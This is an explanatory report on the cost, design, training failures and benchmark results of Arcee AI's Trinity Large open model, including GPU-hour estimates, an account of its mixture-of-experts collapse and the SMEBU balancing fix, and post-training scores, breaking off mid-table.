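H200 prices varied widely too. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that AWS charged $34.61 an hour for eight H200s before the increase, or $4.33 each. At that rate, renting the chips for Nano and Mini would have cost $4 million. At the October 2025 contract price for the H100, a similar chip with less memory, it would have cost $1.6 million. The midpoint is about $2.8 million.

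AFM-4.5B was much cheaper to train. Training a dense model of that size on 8 trillion tokens takes roughly 150,000 hours on H100-class chips, assuming they reach 40% of their rated speed. At $2 an hour, that is about $300,000, some of which may fall outside the $20 million.

### What the 33 days leave out

Before releasing Preview, Arcee also used the B300 cluster for context extension and for a first round of post-training.

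Context extension was probably cheap. Its dataset held 117 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. Long texts take more computing per token, about three times as much at the length Arcee used, but one pass through the data should still have taken less than a day. Arcee also ran trial versions but hasn't said how many.

Atkins put the post-training dataset of example responses at 230 billion tokens, which the full cluster could also process in about a day. Arcee used about 1,000 of the GPUs for the reinforcement learning that followed. Sirovatka and colleagues call this stage short but don't give its length. If all the work after pretraining took the equivalent of a week on the full cluster, it cost about $1.7 million. The cost would have been $0.5 million for three days at the lowest plausible price and $4.2 million for two weeks at the highest.

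The largest uncertainty is the cost of the failed early attempts. Atkins said the first ten days went badly, with the model breaking down after around a trillion tokens. The main run averaged about two days per trillion tokens, so ten days would have been enough for several failed attempts. Ten days on the whole cluster would have cost about $2.4 million.

It is unclear from the sources whether the 33 days include those ten. Arcee AI wrote that it had budgeted for "just over 30 days" on the machines, which suggests that they do. Atkins also brought up the ten days when Lambert asked about the final run. But Arcee says the "full pretraining run" took 33 days, which more naturally means a run that excludes the failures. It also changed the number of ordinary, non-expert layers after the failures, so it almost certainly had to start again from zero.

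The dates fit both readings. Trinity Large was already in training when Arcee published its *Manifesto* on 1 December, and Preview came out eight weeks later, which left enough time for ten bad days, 33 good ones and two weeks of further work. If Arcee rented the cluster for all eight weeks, it would have paid nearly $14 million at DataCrunch's price, most of the project's budget.

The later post-training of Trinity-Large-Thinking took at most about 1.66 million H100-hours, and most of its cost is probably not included in the $20 million. SemiAnalysis put the price of one-year contracts at $2 to $2.35 an hour between late January and March 2026. At those rates, 1.66 million hours would cost $3.3 million to $3.9 million, though a two-month rental might have cost more per hour.

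### Checking the hours against the arithmetic

There is a second way to estimate the computing in a training run, which needs only the size of the model and the amount of text. Each active parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations per training token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into predicting the next token. The other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For Trinity Large:

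6 × 13 billion active parameters × 17 trillion tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing this total by 2,048 GPUs and the 2.85 million seconds in 33 days gives about 227 trillion operations per second per GPU. The formula leaves out the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens, which would add at most about a fifth.

How good that is depends on the chip's rated speed, which varies with the number format. DataCrunch's figure of 14,000 trillion operations per second for the B300 applies to 4-bit numbers. Arcee trained Trinity Large with 16-bit numbers, having given up on a faster 8-bit format after the early failures. Nvidia rates the chip at about 2,250 trillion operations per second for 16-bit work, so Arcee's GPUs averaged about 10% of their rated speed. If the 33 days include the ten bad ones, the successful run took 23 days and averaged about 14%.

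This percentage is called utilisation. It can be as low as 10% even if the chips are never switched off, because they also spend time fetching parameters from memory, exchanging data with other GPUs and waiting for the slowest one to finish. A very sparse model lowers utilisation further, because each expert handles only a small share of the tokens, so the chip does less arithmetic for every parameter it fetches. Arcee was also slowed down because the B300 was new. The data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs, and some versions of PyTorch, the software underlying the training code, ran slowly on the chip. Switching to a newer version late in the run made training about 5% faster.

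Arcee hasn't published its own utilisation figure, as Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, points out in his notes on the model. The 10% is an estimate, but the inputs would have to be far off for the true figure to be good. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, its December 2024 model, imply about 340 trillion operations per second on each H800, a restricted version of the H100 for the Chinese market. DeepSeek got about 50% more work out of each chip than Arcee did, even though its chips were older, partly because it used the 8-bit format that Arcee had abandoned.

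Renters pay for chips by the hour, so low utilisation raises the bill. At 35% of rated speed, the B300s would have needed about 470,000 GPU-hours for the same training and cost $2.3 million instead of $8 million. An outsider who knew only Trinity's size and token count, and assumed a typical 35%, would have underestimated the cost by more than two thirds. A company planning its first large run on a new chip should budget using the utilisation it has measured on that chip.

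### Staff, data and storage

The figure of 30 employees usually given for Arcee looks about right. The technical report lists 16 Arcee authors and names 13 other people at the company in its acknowledgments, 29 in total. Arcee hasn't published what it pays them. At an average of $300,000 a year each, including taxes and benefits, 30 people would cost $4.5 million over six months. The total would be $3 million at $200,000 each and $6 million at $400,000. These rates are assumptions for a San Francisco startup with both researchers and other staff. Any shares given to employees would add to their pay without using the company's cash.

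At $400,000 a year each, Arcee's 13 researchers alone would have cost $2.6 million over six months. Arcee said the $20 million included salaries but did not say whose, so the company-wide figure may be too high.

The price of the data is undisclosed, but the synthetic part alone must have taken a lot of computing. Of the more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web pages, 1 trillion were text in languages other than English and 800 billion were code. If generating a million tokens cost ten cents, 8 trillion would cost $800,000, but DatologyAI hasn't said which models did the rewriting or how efficiently they ran.

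The price Arcee paid could also have been well above or below DatologyAI's costs. Atkins described the DatologyAI team as almost an extension of Arcee's own and said a good Trinity model was good for DatologyAI too, which would give DatologyAI a reason to offer a discount. DatologyAI may also be able to sell the same text, or the methods behind it, to other customers.

Storing the text was a minor expense. At nearly five bytes per token, the 20-trillion-token dataset takes up roughly 100 terabytes, which costs a few thousand dollars a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage. Copies of the model and the fast storage that feeds a cluster cost more, but still little compared with the GPUs.

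### How much of the $20 million remains

The table adds up the estimates, in millions of dollars. The middle column includes half the cost of the failed runs, because the 33 days may already include those runs.

| Item (all estimates) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Trinity Large, 33 days | 5.7 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Failed first runs, if extra | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Context extension and post-training up to January | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
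| Nano and Mini | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| AFM-4.5B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Salaries, about 30 people for six months | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Total | 10.8 | 18.5 | 27.7 |
| Left for data, small experiments and everything else | 9.2 | 1.5 | none |

The $20 million is believable, but outsiders can't explain it in detail. The high column can't be right as a whole, since it exceeds the budget by nearly $8 million even without the cost of data. The middle column leaves $1.5 million for more than 20 trillion tokens of specially prepared text and two months of design experiments, which seems tight. Either DatologyAI charged very little, or Arcee spent less than the middle estimate on something else, most likely the B300s. At Ionstream's $3.50 an hour, the three items that used the big cluster would cost about $3.2 million less in total, leaving $4.7 million.

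The contract for the cluster and DatologyAI's invoice would resolve most of the uncertainty about the run's cost. An investor considering a similar project could reasonably ask to see both.

### Comparing Trinity with other models

Arcee's $20 million for Trinity is an all-in figure that covers four models. The best-known training cost for an open model, DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million, covers only the final run, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's technical report multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The report stated that the result excluded earlier research and experiments. The $5.6 million also excludes salaries and data.

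Comparing one company's final-run cost with another's all-in cost mostly shows differences in what each chose to count. Arcee's all-in cost was about two and a half times the middle estimate for its main run, even though it had little money to spend on experiments. A richer company that tries many ideas before each final run would have a much higher ratio, so multiplying DeepSeek's $5.6 million by two and a half would not give its all-in cost.

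A fairer comparison uses GPU-hours. DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI and Ai2 have each published enough to calculate the GPU-hours for an open model. The last column prices all the hours at DeepSeek's rate of $2 for Hopper-generation chips, and counts each of Trinity's B300-hours as two Hopper hours because the B300 is roughly twice as fast.

| Model | Released | Operations, in trillion trillions (estimate) | GPU-hours | Estimated cost at $2 per Hopper hour |
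|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 2.7 million (H800) | $5.3 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 | 2.4 million (H100) | $4.8 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | token count not published | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 1.1 | 1.4 million (H100) | $2.8 million |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 1.3 | 1.6 million (B300) | $6.5 million |

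The rows for DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity cover only pretraining, while the others may include later stages. The figures are not what the companies paid. DeepSeek, for instance, trained V3 on its own chips.

On this basis Trinity Large had the most expensive run of the five, although it needed only about 40% as many operations as DeepSeek-V3. The sparse design reduced the arithmetic, but low utilisation more than cancelled the saving. In return for the higher cost, the B300s let Arcee finish in January, and Atkins said they were the only way to train a model of this size in the time available. Arcee's project was unusual in how little it spent on everything except the final run.

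Costs for reasoning models are even easier to misread. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1, had cost $294,000. That again covers only GPU time at $2 an hour, and excludes the $5.6 million for V3. The comparable figure for Trinity-Large-Thinking is its post-training cost, which Arcee hasn't published. CNBC reported in November 2025 that another Chinese reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had cost $4.6 million to train. Its developer, Moonshot AI, said the figure wasn't official and that training costs were hard to state because so much of the spending went on research and experiments.

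Cost figures for the leading closed models are scarcer and older. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model released the year before, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That is several times the estimate for Trinity's main run. Figures in the billions usually describe a whole company's spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released made up only a small part of this. Costs at the leading labs have probably risen since then. The $5 billion is a better comparison for Arcee's $20 million than the cost of a final run, because it includes experiments and failed attempts, although it leaves out staff and data.

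## Designing and stabilising the model on a one-month budget

Arcee had money for just over 30 days on its cluster of 2,048 B300 GPUs, and this limit shaped most of the design of Trinity Large. To train a 400-billion-parameter model that quickly, Arcee combined several techniques with which it had little experience. The first runs broke down after about a trillion tokens. Arcee then made six changes at once and got a run that worked, but never found out which of them had fixed the problem.

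### Choices that saved time

Arcee spent about two months choosing an architecture and building it into the training software. It couldn't afford to test many ideas at full size. Atkins told Interconnects that the team looked instead for published techniques that another lab had already used or that came with convincing experiments.

The largest saving came from sparsity. For each token, the router picks 4 of 256 experts, or 1.56%. Arcee AI lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.13%, GLM-4.5 at 5% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 6.25%. Of the models it compares, only Llama 4 Maverick is sparser, at 0.78%. GLM-4.5, whose base model Arcee wanted to match, has about two and a half times as many active parameters as Trinity Large. At the same speed per operation, training a model with that many active parameters would have taken about 80 days on Arcee's cluster instead of 33. The real difference would be smaller,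 because denser models use more of the chips' capacity.

The risk is that each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. The average expert in Trinity Large gets one token in 64, compared with one in 16 in Trinity Mini. Arcee also had Trinity Large send each token to four large experts instead of the eight smaller ones Mini uses, because GPUs do a few large multiplications faster than many small ones.

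Arcee also limited the attention mechanism. In 45 of the 60 layers, the model relates each token only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Every fourth layer covers the whole text. Arcee pretrained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, a length at which this pattern saves only about a fifth of the comparisons between tokens. It saves nearly three quarters at the end of a 256,000-token text, so most of the benefit came later, in context extension and in running the finished model.

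With this pattern the model might lose track of facts far back in a text, since only the 15 global layers can reach them directly. Sirovatka and colleagues tested this by having the model find one planted fact among similar decoys. Trinity Large scored 0.994 out of 1 at 256,000 tokens and 0.976 at 512,000, twice the length of its longest training texts, but only 0.42 at a million. The scores up to 512,000 tokens show that the model can retrieve distant facts, though this is easier than reasoning over a long document.

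### A new optimizer and bigger batches

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. Arcee had trained AFM-4.5B with Adam, the usual optimizer, which sizes each parameter's adjustment by that parameter's own recent history. For the Trinity models, it switched to Muon for most of the network. Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at a time and evens out the update by setting all its singular values to one, so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. Models tend to learn more per token with Muon, and it stores one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two.

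Lambert thought this was risky and said that even Ai2, where he worked, would have wanted serious evidence first. Arcee's evidence was mainly that Moonshot AI had just released a good Kimi model trained with Muon. Nobody had trained a model of that size with and without Muon and compared the results. No version of Muon for thousands of GPUs was widely available either, so Arcee adapted one from a Microsoft code repository. It also normalised some of the numbers inside the attention mechanism, because other labs had seen them grow too large when training with Muon.

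Muon still looks like a good choice. Hernanz (2026) reports in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* that most of the leading open mixture-of-experts models used it by October 2026. As the title suggests, Muon may also have contributed to Arcee's trouble.

Muon also works better with large batches, which suited a company in a hurry. All the GPUs must exchange results after every batch, so larger batches mean fewer pauses, but past a certain size the model learns little from the extra text. Trinity Large started with about 100 million tokens per batch, three times as many as Mini. After 4.9 trillion tokens, Arcee raised this to 134 million by giving each GPU eight sequences per batch instead of six. The whole run adjusted the model roughly 139,000 times, about once every 20 seconds.

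Arcee also took a risk on B300 chips to train the model faster. Atkins told VentureBeat that training on the previous generation would have taken two to three months. But Arcee decided against training the model to predict several tokens at once, because it was already trying so many new things.

### Having another company write the data

Arcee left the pretraining data to DatologyAI. Developers of large models are running short of good text, and adding more ordinary web pages brings smaller and smaller gains, a problem *BeyondWeb* calls a data wall. DatologyAI addresses this by having a language model rewrite good existing pages.

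DatologyAI's software first selects high-quality documents from the web. A model then rewrites each one in several ways: as questions and answers, in the tone of a teacher, or in a denser form that conveys the same information in fewer tokens. A rambling forum thread about a bug might become a short explanation followed by a worked fix. DatologyAI did much the same with code files and with text in other languages. Denser text helps a company that pays for training by the day, because the model takes in more information each day on the cluster.

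Maini (2025), in *BeyondWeb*, also warns that naive rewriting may bring modest improvements at great cost. DatologyAI's own tests support its version of rewriting. *Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026) reports that small models trained on a sample of its multilingual data matched strong public models with 4 to 10 times less computing. But Atkins said that results from small-scale data experiments don't always hold at full scale, and that the dataset for Trinity Large took a lot of iteration.

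The rewriting was itself a big computing job. In the *Manifesto*, Arcee AI said DatologyAI had generated 10 trillion tokens in a month, on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100s. Running at that peak for the full month would have taken almost 1.5 million GPU-hours, nearly as many as pretraining Trinity Large, though on older chips. The actual GPU-hours must have been fewer. Both companies later put the output at just over 8 trillion tokens, which DatologyAI combined with 12 trillion tokens of selected web text.

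Arcee's full dataset had 20 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion were synthetic. The training run used 17 trillion tokens, or 85% of the dataset, so it included about 7 trillion synthetic tokens if the synthetic text was spread evenly. The Decoder wrote that more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion were synthetic, but that figure is for the full dataset.

Arcee's schedule also forced it to finalise Trinity's token vocabulary before the multilingual data was ready, so the model splits text in some languages into more tokens than its rivals do. It needs about 12% more tokens than DeepSeek's R1 for the same Chinese text and 17% more for Korean, and users pay for the extra tokens.

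### How the experts collapsed

Arcee used the two practice models, Nano and Mini, to test Muon, the attention pattern and the code for training experts, and both trained on 10 trillion tokens without trouble. But both were less sparse than Trinity Large, and Arcee trained them on a different chip.

At first the big run looked like the small ones. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, fell as expected, and tokens were spread fairly evenly across the experts. Then the routers began to drift, sending more and more tokens to some experts and fewer to others, until some experts collapsed. The loss stopped falling and scores on test questions stopped rising. This happened at around a trillion tokens, about 10,000 adjustments into the run.

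Uneven loads tend to get worse by themselves, because an expert that gets more tokens learns more, which makes the router more likely to choose it again. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes how neglected experts get too little signal to learn from, while popular ones become bottlenecks. On Arcee's cluster, each machine split a layer's experts across its eight GPUs, 32 to a GPU. If one GPU held the popular experts, the other seven and the rest of the cluster had to wait for it.

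Arcee tracked the problem with a measure called MaxVio, short for maximal violation:

MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − mean load) / mean load

If the experts in a layer get 100 tokens each on average and the busiest gets 300, MaxVio is 2. It is 0 when the load is perfectly balanced, and for Trinity Large it reaches its maximum of 63 when every token goes to the same expert. In the failed runs, MaxVio stayed steady and then rose sharply as the experts collapsed.

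Arcee first tried cautious repairs. It lowered the learning rate, which makes every adjustment smaller, and changed two settings in the layers that keep numbers within a normal range. Each repair helped for a while, but then the same failure came back.

### From fixed steps to SMEBU

Arcee suspected its method for balancing the experts, which it had taken from DeepSeek. The router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1, and the method adds a small number, the bias, to each score before the router picks the top four. After every batch, the method lowers the bias of each expert that got more tokens than average and raises the bias of each one that got fewer. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much weight the layer gives to their outputs.

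In DeepSeek's version, all these steps are the same size. An expert 1% over the average load gets the same correction as one at three times the average. Sirovatka and colleagues argue that the biases can never settle as a result. Once an expert is close to balance, a full-size step pushes it past the target, and the next one pushes it back. More experts make this worse, because more biases jump at once. Going from 128 experts to 256 makes a layer's combined jump about 40% larger.

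The replacement is called SMEBU, for Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates. It starts by measuring how far each expert is from the average:

v = (mean load − load) / mean load

It then calculates a step:

step = λ × tanh(κ × v)

The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and flattens at 1 and −1. Small imbalances therefore get proportionally small corrections, and no correction exceeds λ. Arcee set λ to 0.0005 and κ, which controls how soon the curve flattens, to 2. For an average load of 100 tokens, the corrections are as follows, with the old rule set to the same maximum for comparison.

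| Tokens sent to the expert | v | Step under the old rule | Step under SMEBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −2 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| 110 | −0.1 | −0.0005 | −0.0001 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | +0.0005 | +0.00038 |

The software then subtracts the average step from every step, so that the biases don't all drift up or down together. Next it applies momentum, which averages the new step with the previous movement. If an expert alternates between too many tokens and too few, successive steps partly cancel out. If the steps are equal in size, the bias ends up moving by only a third of each one.

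Arcee capped the steps because of early tests in which corrections grew in proportion to the imbalance, without limit. MaxVio fell quickly at first, but training later became unstable.

These steps are tiny compared with the scores they correct. If the router scores one expert 0.1 too high for every token, the bias needs about 200 full-size steps to cancel the error. That many steps took more than an hour on Arcee's cluster.

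### Six changes at once

Arcee had tried SMEBU only briefly, at very small scale. With its time on the cluster running out, it put SMEBU into the main run together with five other changes.

| Change | What it is meant to do | Did Trinity Mini have it? |
|---|---|---|
| SMEBU in place of fixed steps | Let the biases settle near balance | No |
| 16-bit numbers in place of MXFP8, an 8-bit format | Reduce rounding errors | Yes |
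| z-loss, a penalty on very large raw scores for the next token | Stop those scores from growing without limit | Not stated |
| A small penalty for uneven expert use within one sequence | Balance each sequence as well as the whole batch | Apparently not |
| Six ordinary dense layers at the start, up from three | Give the routers steadier input | No, it had two |
| A mask between unrelated documents in the same sequence | Remove a source of noise | No |

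The experts stayed balanced after that, and the loss kept falling to the end of the run.

The z-loss, one of the six changes, can't have helped stabilise the run, because a bug in the training code had set its weight to zero. Arcee noticed later, when the largest raw scores were still growing, and added the z-loss in the middle of the run. It had planned a weight of 0.0001 but had to settle for a hundredth of that, 0.000001, because larger values now destabilised the model. The smaller weight still stopped the scores from growing.

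Arcee ran no ablations, which are tests that add or remove one change at a time, on the other five changes. It hardly had time for them. The failure took about a trillion tokens, or two days of training, to appear, so removing each of the five in turn would have occupied the whole cluster for ten days. Even then, the tests might not have shown which changes helped, since two may work only in combination.

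*Trinity Large & torchtitan* (Sirovatka, 2026), the slides for a Prime Intellect engineer's conference talk on the project, lists "random expert collapse" among the problems and gives the solution as "one golden goose run".

The number format deserves more suspicion than it has received. Of the six changes, only the change of format clearly returned to a setting used for Mini, which had trained without trouble even with the old balancing rule and fewer dense layers. But Trinity Large also differed from Mini in ways that Arcee didn't reverse, especially sparsity, so the 8-bit format may have been harmless. In March 2026 PyTorch reported that MXFP8 trained Llama 4 Scout, a model with far fewer experts, 30% faster than 16-bit numbers and just as well.

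The cost of the next model depends heavily on which explanation is right. If Trinity Large had kept the 8-bit format and gained the same 30%, the 33-day run would have taken about 25 days. The extra dense layers, by contrast, barely slowed training. They removed about 21 billion parameters, which accounts for the drop from the planned 420 billion to just under 400 billion, but hardly changed the number of active ones. For a team that copies Arcee's recipe and can run only one ablation, the number format is therefore the more useful thing to test.

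### What other teams have found

Other developers share Arcee's doubts about fixed steps. Hernanz notes that Moonshot AI, in its Kimi K3 report, complains that a fixed step either adapts slowly or oscillates. Kimi K3 calculates each bias directly from the latest router scores. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain-scan model that uses centring, a cap on the bias itself, and steps proportional to the imbalance. The model's developers say these changes together reliably prevented collapse.

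*PixelMoE* (2026), on an image generator, uses a rule that addresses only half of Arcee's objection. The most unbalanced experts get the largest steps, but the software rescales the steps to the same overall size after every batch, so the biases still can't settle.

Hernanz's experiments point to a different problem, in the first layer with experts. He trained small models with either Adam or Muon, using the fixed-step rule, and measured how large the biases had to become to keep the experts balanced. In that first layer, the gap between the highest and lowest bias averaged 0.084 with Adam and 0.194 with Muon, while the other layers differed much less. Early in training, the busiest expert in the first layer got four to seven times its fair share of tokens.

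The biases in these runs reacted too slowly. They needed hundreds of steps to cancel a preference that all the tokens shared, and making each step four times larger removed most of the overload. SMEBU would be the wrong fix for this, because it makes the steps smaller. Halving Muon's learning rate removed about three quarters of the increase in the gap, which fits Arcee's finding that a lower learning rate helped for a time.

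Hernanz's models had at most 108 million active parameters, less than a hundredth of Trinity's, and the overload appeared early instead of after a trillion tokens, so he may have been studying a different failure. Still, his results are a reason not to assume that overshooting biases caused Arcee's collapse just because a fix for overshooting was among the changes that ended it.

Two larger models had similar trouble. In early runs of Laguna M.1, which also used Muon, the experts began collapsing at about 450 billion tokens, one layer after another. Its developers had left out a scaling of Muon's adjustments that an earlier model, Moonlight, had used. Arcee left it out too, including in its successful run, so the omission can't be the whole explanation. Muon may make balancing harder, but models can also run into trouble without it. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with Adam, and by 12 trillion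 tokens the busiest expert in its first expert layer was getting about 12 times an even share of the tokens.

In both models, the earliest expert layers had the worst problems. Arcee's extra dense layers replaced the three earliest expert layers in Trinity Large, so they were plausibly part of the fix.

A trial run on a smaller model with Trinity Large's sparsity might have caught the problem. Mini took 45 days to train on 10 trillion tokens, so a model of its size could have reached a trillion tokens in four or five days. That would have taken about 55,000 H200-hours, slightly more GPU-hours than the big cluster provides in a day. The trial might have missed a failure that depends on size or on the 8-bit format, but it would have tested the riskiest design choice for a small part of the budget.

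### Faulty chips and lost days

Each day on the cluster amounted to 49,152 GPU-hours (2,048 GPUs × 24 hours), even if training made no progress. That is 3% of the main run, enough to train on about 500 billion tokens. The couple of days when the data centre took the machines offline amounted to nearly 100,000 GPU-hours, and the ten bad days at the start amounted to about 490,000. It isn't public whether Arcee got any money back for the days offline.

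Because all the GPUs work on the same batch, one faulty chip can stop the whole cluster. The new B300s repeatedly reported errors, though Nvidia's firmware updates gradually reduced the problem. Arcee and Prime Intellect had expected faults and focused on restarting quickly, using spare machines that were ready to take over and fast shared storage. An alarm went off if the cluster hadn't finished a batch within three minutes, so a stalled job wasted only about 100 GPU-hours before someone knew about it.

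Software could delay training just as much. Sirovatka mentions a PyTorch upgrade that cut training speed by 10%, which would have added more than three days over the full run. The engineers searched through the daily test versions of PyTorch until they found one that worked well on the B300.

### Mixing up the documents

Late in the run Arcee also changed how it fed text to the model. Most documents are short, but a 100,000-token manual fills 12 training sequences, which ordinary software puts one after another. Some batches then contain too much of one subject, and later training has to undo part of what the model learned from them.

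Arcee's solution was the Random Sequential Document Buffer (RSDB), which holds thousands of documents in memory for each GPU, with a bookmark in each one. To fill a training sequence, the software picks a document at random and reads on from the bookmark. If the document ends before the sequence is full, the software picks another. The next part of a long document may not appear until much later.

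To measure the effect, Arcee divided each batch into small portions and compared the highest loss among them with the average. In a small experiment, RSDB reduced this difference by 46%. Without RSDB, Arcee needed batches seven times as large to get the same reduction.

That convinced Arcee to add RSDB to the main run before the last phase of data, roughly the final 3 trillion tokens. The difference shrank by a factor of 4.2, and the variation in loss from one batch to the next shrank by a factor of 2.4. Some of the improvement may have come from the data, because the mix of text changed at the same time. RSDB was added too late to have helped end the collapse of the experts.

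### What "zero loss spikes" means

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a model's errors during training, which can ruin a run or force the developers to return to an earlier checkpoint. Sirovatka and colleagues write that all three Trinity models completed training without one. NVIDIA goes further, saying Arcee's work proved that such models can scale reliably without loss spikes.

The claim of zero loss spikes is true of the run that Arcee finished, but it leaves out the runs that Arcee abandoned. In those, the loss reportedly stopped falling rather than spiking, so an alarm for loss spikes might never have gone off. AI Council's *Trinity*, the announcement of a talk about the project, mentions both the zero spikes and the six changes Arcee made when "routing started collapsing mid-run".

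Even during the successful run, Arcee enlarged the batches, added the missing z-loss, switched to RSDB and upgraded PyTorch. Someone had to watch the run and make those decisions, so a company that budgets for a month of GPUs should also budget for engineers who can respond at any hour.

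## From base model to Trinity-Large-Thinking, and how good it is

Arcee finished pretraining in January 2026 with a base model that scored about as well as GLM-4.5's base model, the target Arcee had set in July. It then post-trained the model into Preview and later into Trinity-Large-Thinking. The finished model came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of customer service and office errands, but fell well short of it in science and coding. In independent testing, it scored below several much smaller open models.

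### Fine-tuning on examples

Arcee started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of good responses. This works like pretraining, except that the model is trained to predict only the response's tokens, so it doesn't also learn to write like the user. According to Sirovatka and colleagues, the learning rate stayed at or below a tenth of its pretraining peak. A low rate keeps each adjustment to the model small, so the model is less likely to lose what it learned earlier.

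Some of the examples came from public datasets. For the rest, Arcee combined human-written prompts with instructions from stronger "teacher" models, and filtered them for quality, format and length. The technical report's account of post-training doesn't name the teachers, so a customer who avoids Chinese models might want to ask Arcee which ones it used.

Many of the coding examples came from OpenCode, an open-source program in which a language model can edit files and run commands. Arcee ran multi-step tasks in it and recorded every edit, tool call and test result. Unlike finished programs, these recordings show a model how to reach a correct answer as well as what one looks like. They include the loop in which coding agents spend most of their time: changing a file, running the tests, reading the error and trying again.

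Preview got only a little of this training: 20 billion tokens, according to Arcee AI. That is about a thousandth of the pretraining text, or roughly an hour on the big cluster at its pretraining speed. In January Atkins told Interconnects that the SFT data had grown from 20 billion tokens to 230 billion. He didn't say which version of the model used the larger set, but it was presumably the reasoning model, since examples that include the reasoning are much longer. Before Trinity, Arcee's largest SFT dataset had about 5 billion tokens, and the company trained on it for three passes.

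Atkins also simplified this stage. Arcee used to improve its SFT results with model merging and distillation. For Trinity, he wanted a plain method that was easy to debug so that the team could focus on reinforcement learning.

### Learning from rewards

SFT teaches a model to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the choices in the model's own high-scoring attempts more likely, so the model can find methods that were not in any example.

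Where possible, Arcee based rewards on checks that a program could run, such as whether an answer followed a required format exactly. For prompts with no single right answer, it used a reward model, a separate model trained to grade responses. Program checks are usually harder to exploit than a reward model, but someone has to write one for each kind of task.

Arcee had some of the GPUs generate attempts while others updated the parameters. Neither group had to wait for the other, which saves a lot of time when one attempt takes seconds and another takes minutes. The drawback is that the model learns from attempts by a slightly older copy of itself.

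RL is harder with mixture-of-experts models. Varun Singh, who led Arcee's pretraining, told Interconnects that the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them sometimes pick different experts for the same tokens. Training may then adjust experts that had no part in the attempt, and can become unstable.

In January, Atkins said the RL process needed a lot more work, and that the next step was to go from ten environments to a hundred. An environment is a set of tasks with the tools and checker they need. He thought long RL training explained much of why the Chinese models from MiniMax and Z.ai were more useful than one would expect from their benchmark scores. Unlike OpenAI's models, Trinity could not yet make a hundred tool calls before answering, which he called the next major hurdle.

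Arcee then spent two more months on SFT and RL, using H100s instead of the B300 cluster. It says it trained the model on tool-calling sessions, multi-step agent tasks and chains of reasoning. The aim was to fix Preview's weaknesses, which Atkins says were using tools over many turns, keeping track of context and following instructions in long tasks. Arcee hasn't published how many environments it ended up with or how long the RL ran, so a team trying to copy this stage would have much less information than for pretraining.

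### What post-training added

All the versions below have the same pretraining, so the differences between them come from post-training and from how Arcee ran the tests.

| Test | Base | Preview | Reasoning checkpoint, January | Thinking, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.9% | 63.3% | 75% | 76.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 66.0% | 75.2% | 82% | 83.4% |
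| AIME 2025 (a US school mathematics contest) | not published | 24.4% | mid-80s | 96.3% |

The Base scores are only roughly comparable with the others, because a base model needs a few solved questions in the prompt to show it what to do.

Learning to reason made the biggest difference in mathematics. Preview solved about seven of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, and Thinking solved about 29.

Most of the improvement on these three tests had happened by January. Over the next two months, scores rose by little more than a point on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, but by about ten on AIME. Arcee spent those months mainly on agent work, which exam questions don't measure. VentureBeat reports that early users had found Preview "underwhelming" as an agent. Atkins calls Thinking far better than Preview at agent tasks, but Arcee has not published scores for both on the same agent test.

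In January Arcee had a good base model, but Preview had no clear lead over the closest US alternative, Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released as a free download nine months earlier. In Arcee's own comparison, Preview scored higher on MMLU (87.2 to 85.5) and AIME (24.0 to 19.3) but lower on MMLU-Pro (75.2 to 80.5) and GPQA Diamond (63.3 to 69.8).

Arcee warns that Thinking's earlier reasoning must be included in the conversation on every turn, and that without it the model may produce broken tool calls in complex tasks. Many chat programs delete reasoning after each answer to save space. A customer who tests Thinking in an agent program that does this could get much worse results than the published ones.

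### How close it came to Claude Opus

The Decoder wrote in its headline that Trinity-Large-Thinking "rivals Claude Opus in agent tasks", though its article added that the model lagged behind in general reasoning. The Product Hunt launch page, *Trinity-Large-Thinking by Arcee*, called it "the first open model as performant as Opus 4.6". Both claims depend on scores Arcee published. Arcee compared Thinking with Opus 4.6 and three Chinese open models: Z.ai's GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.7 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5.

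| Test | What the model has to do | Trinity | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | Do office errands as an agent | 91.9 | 93.3 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
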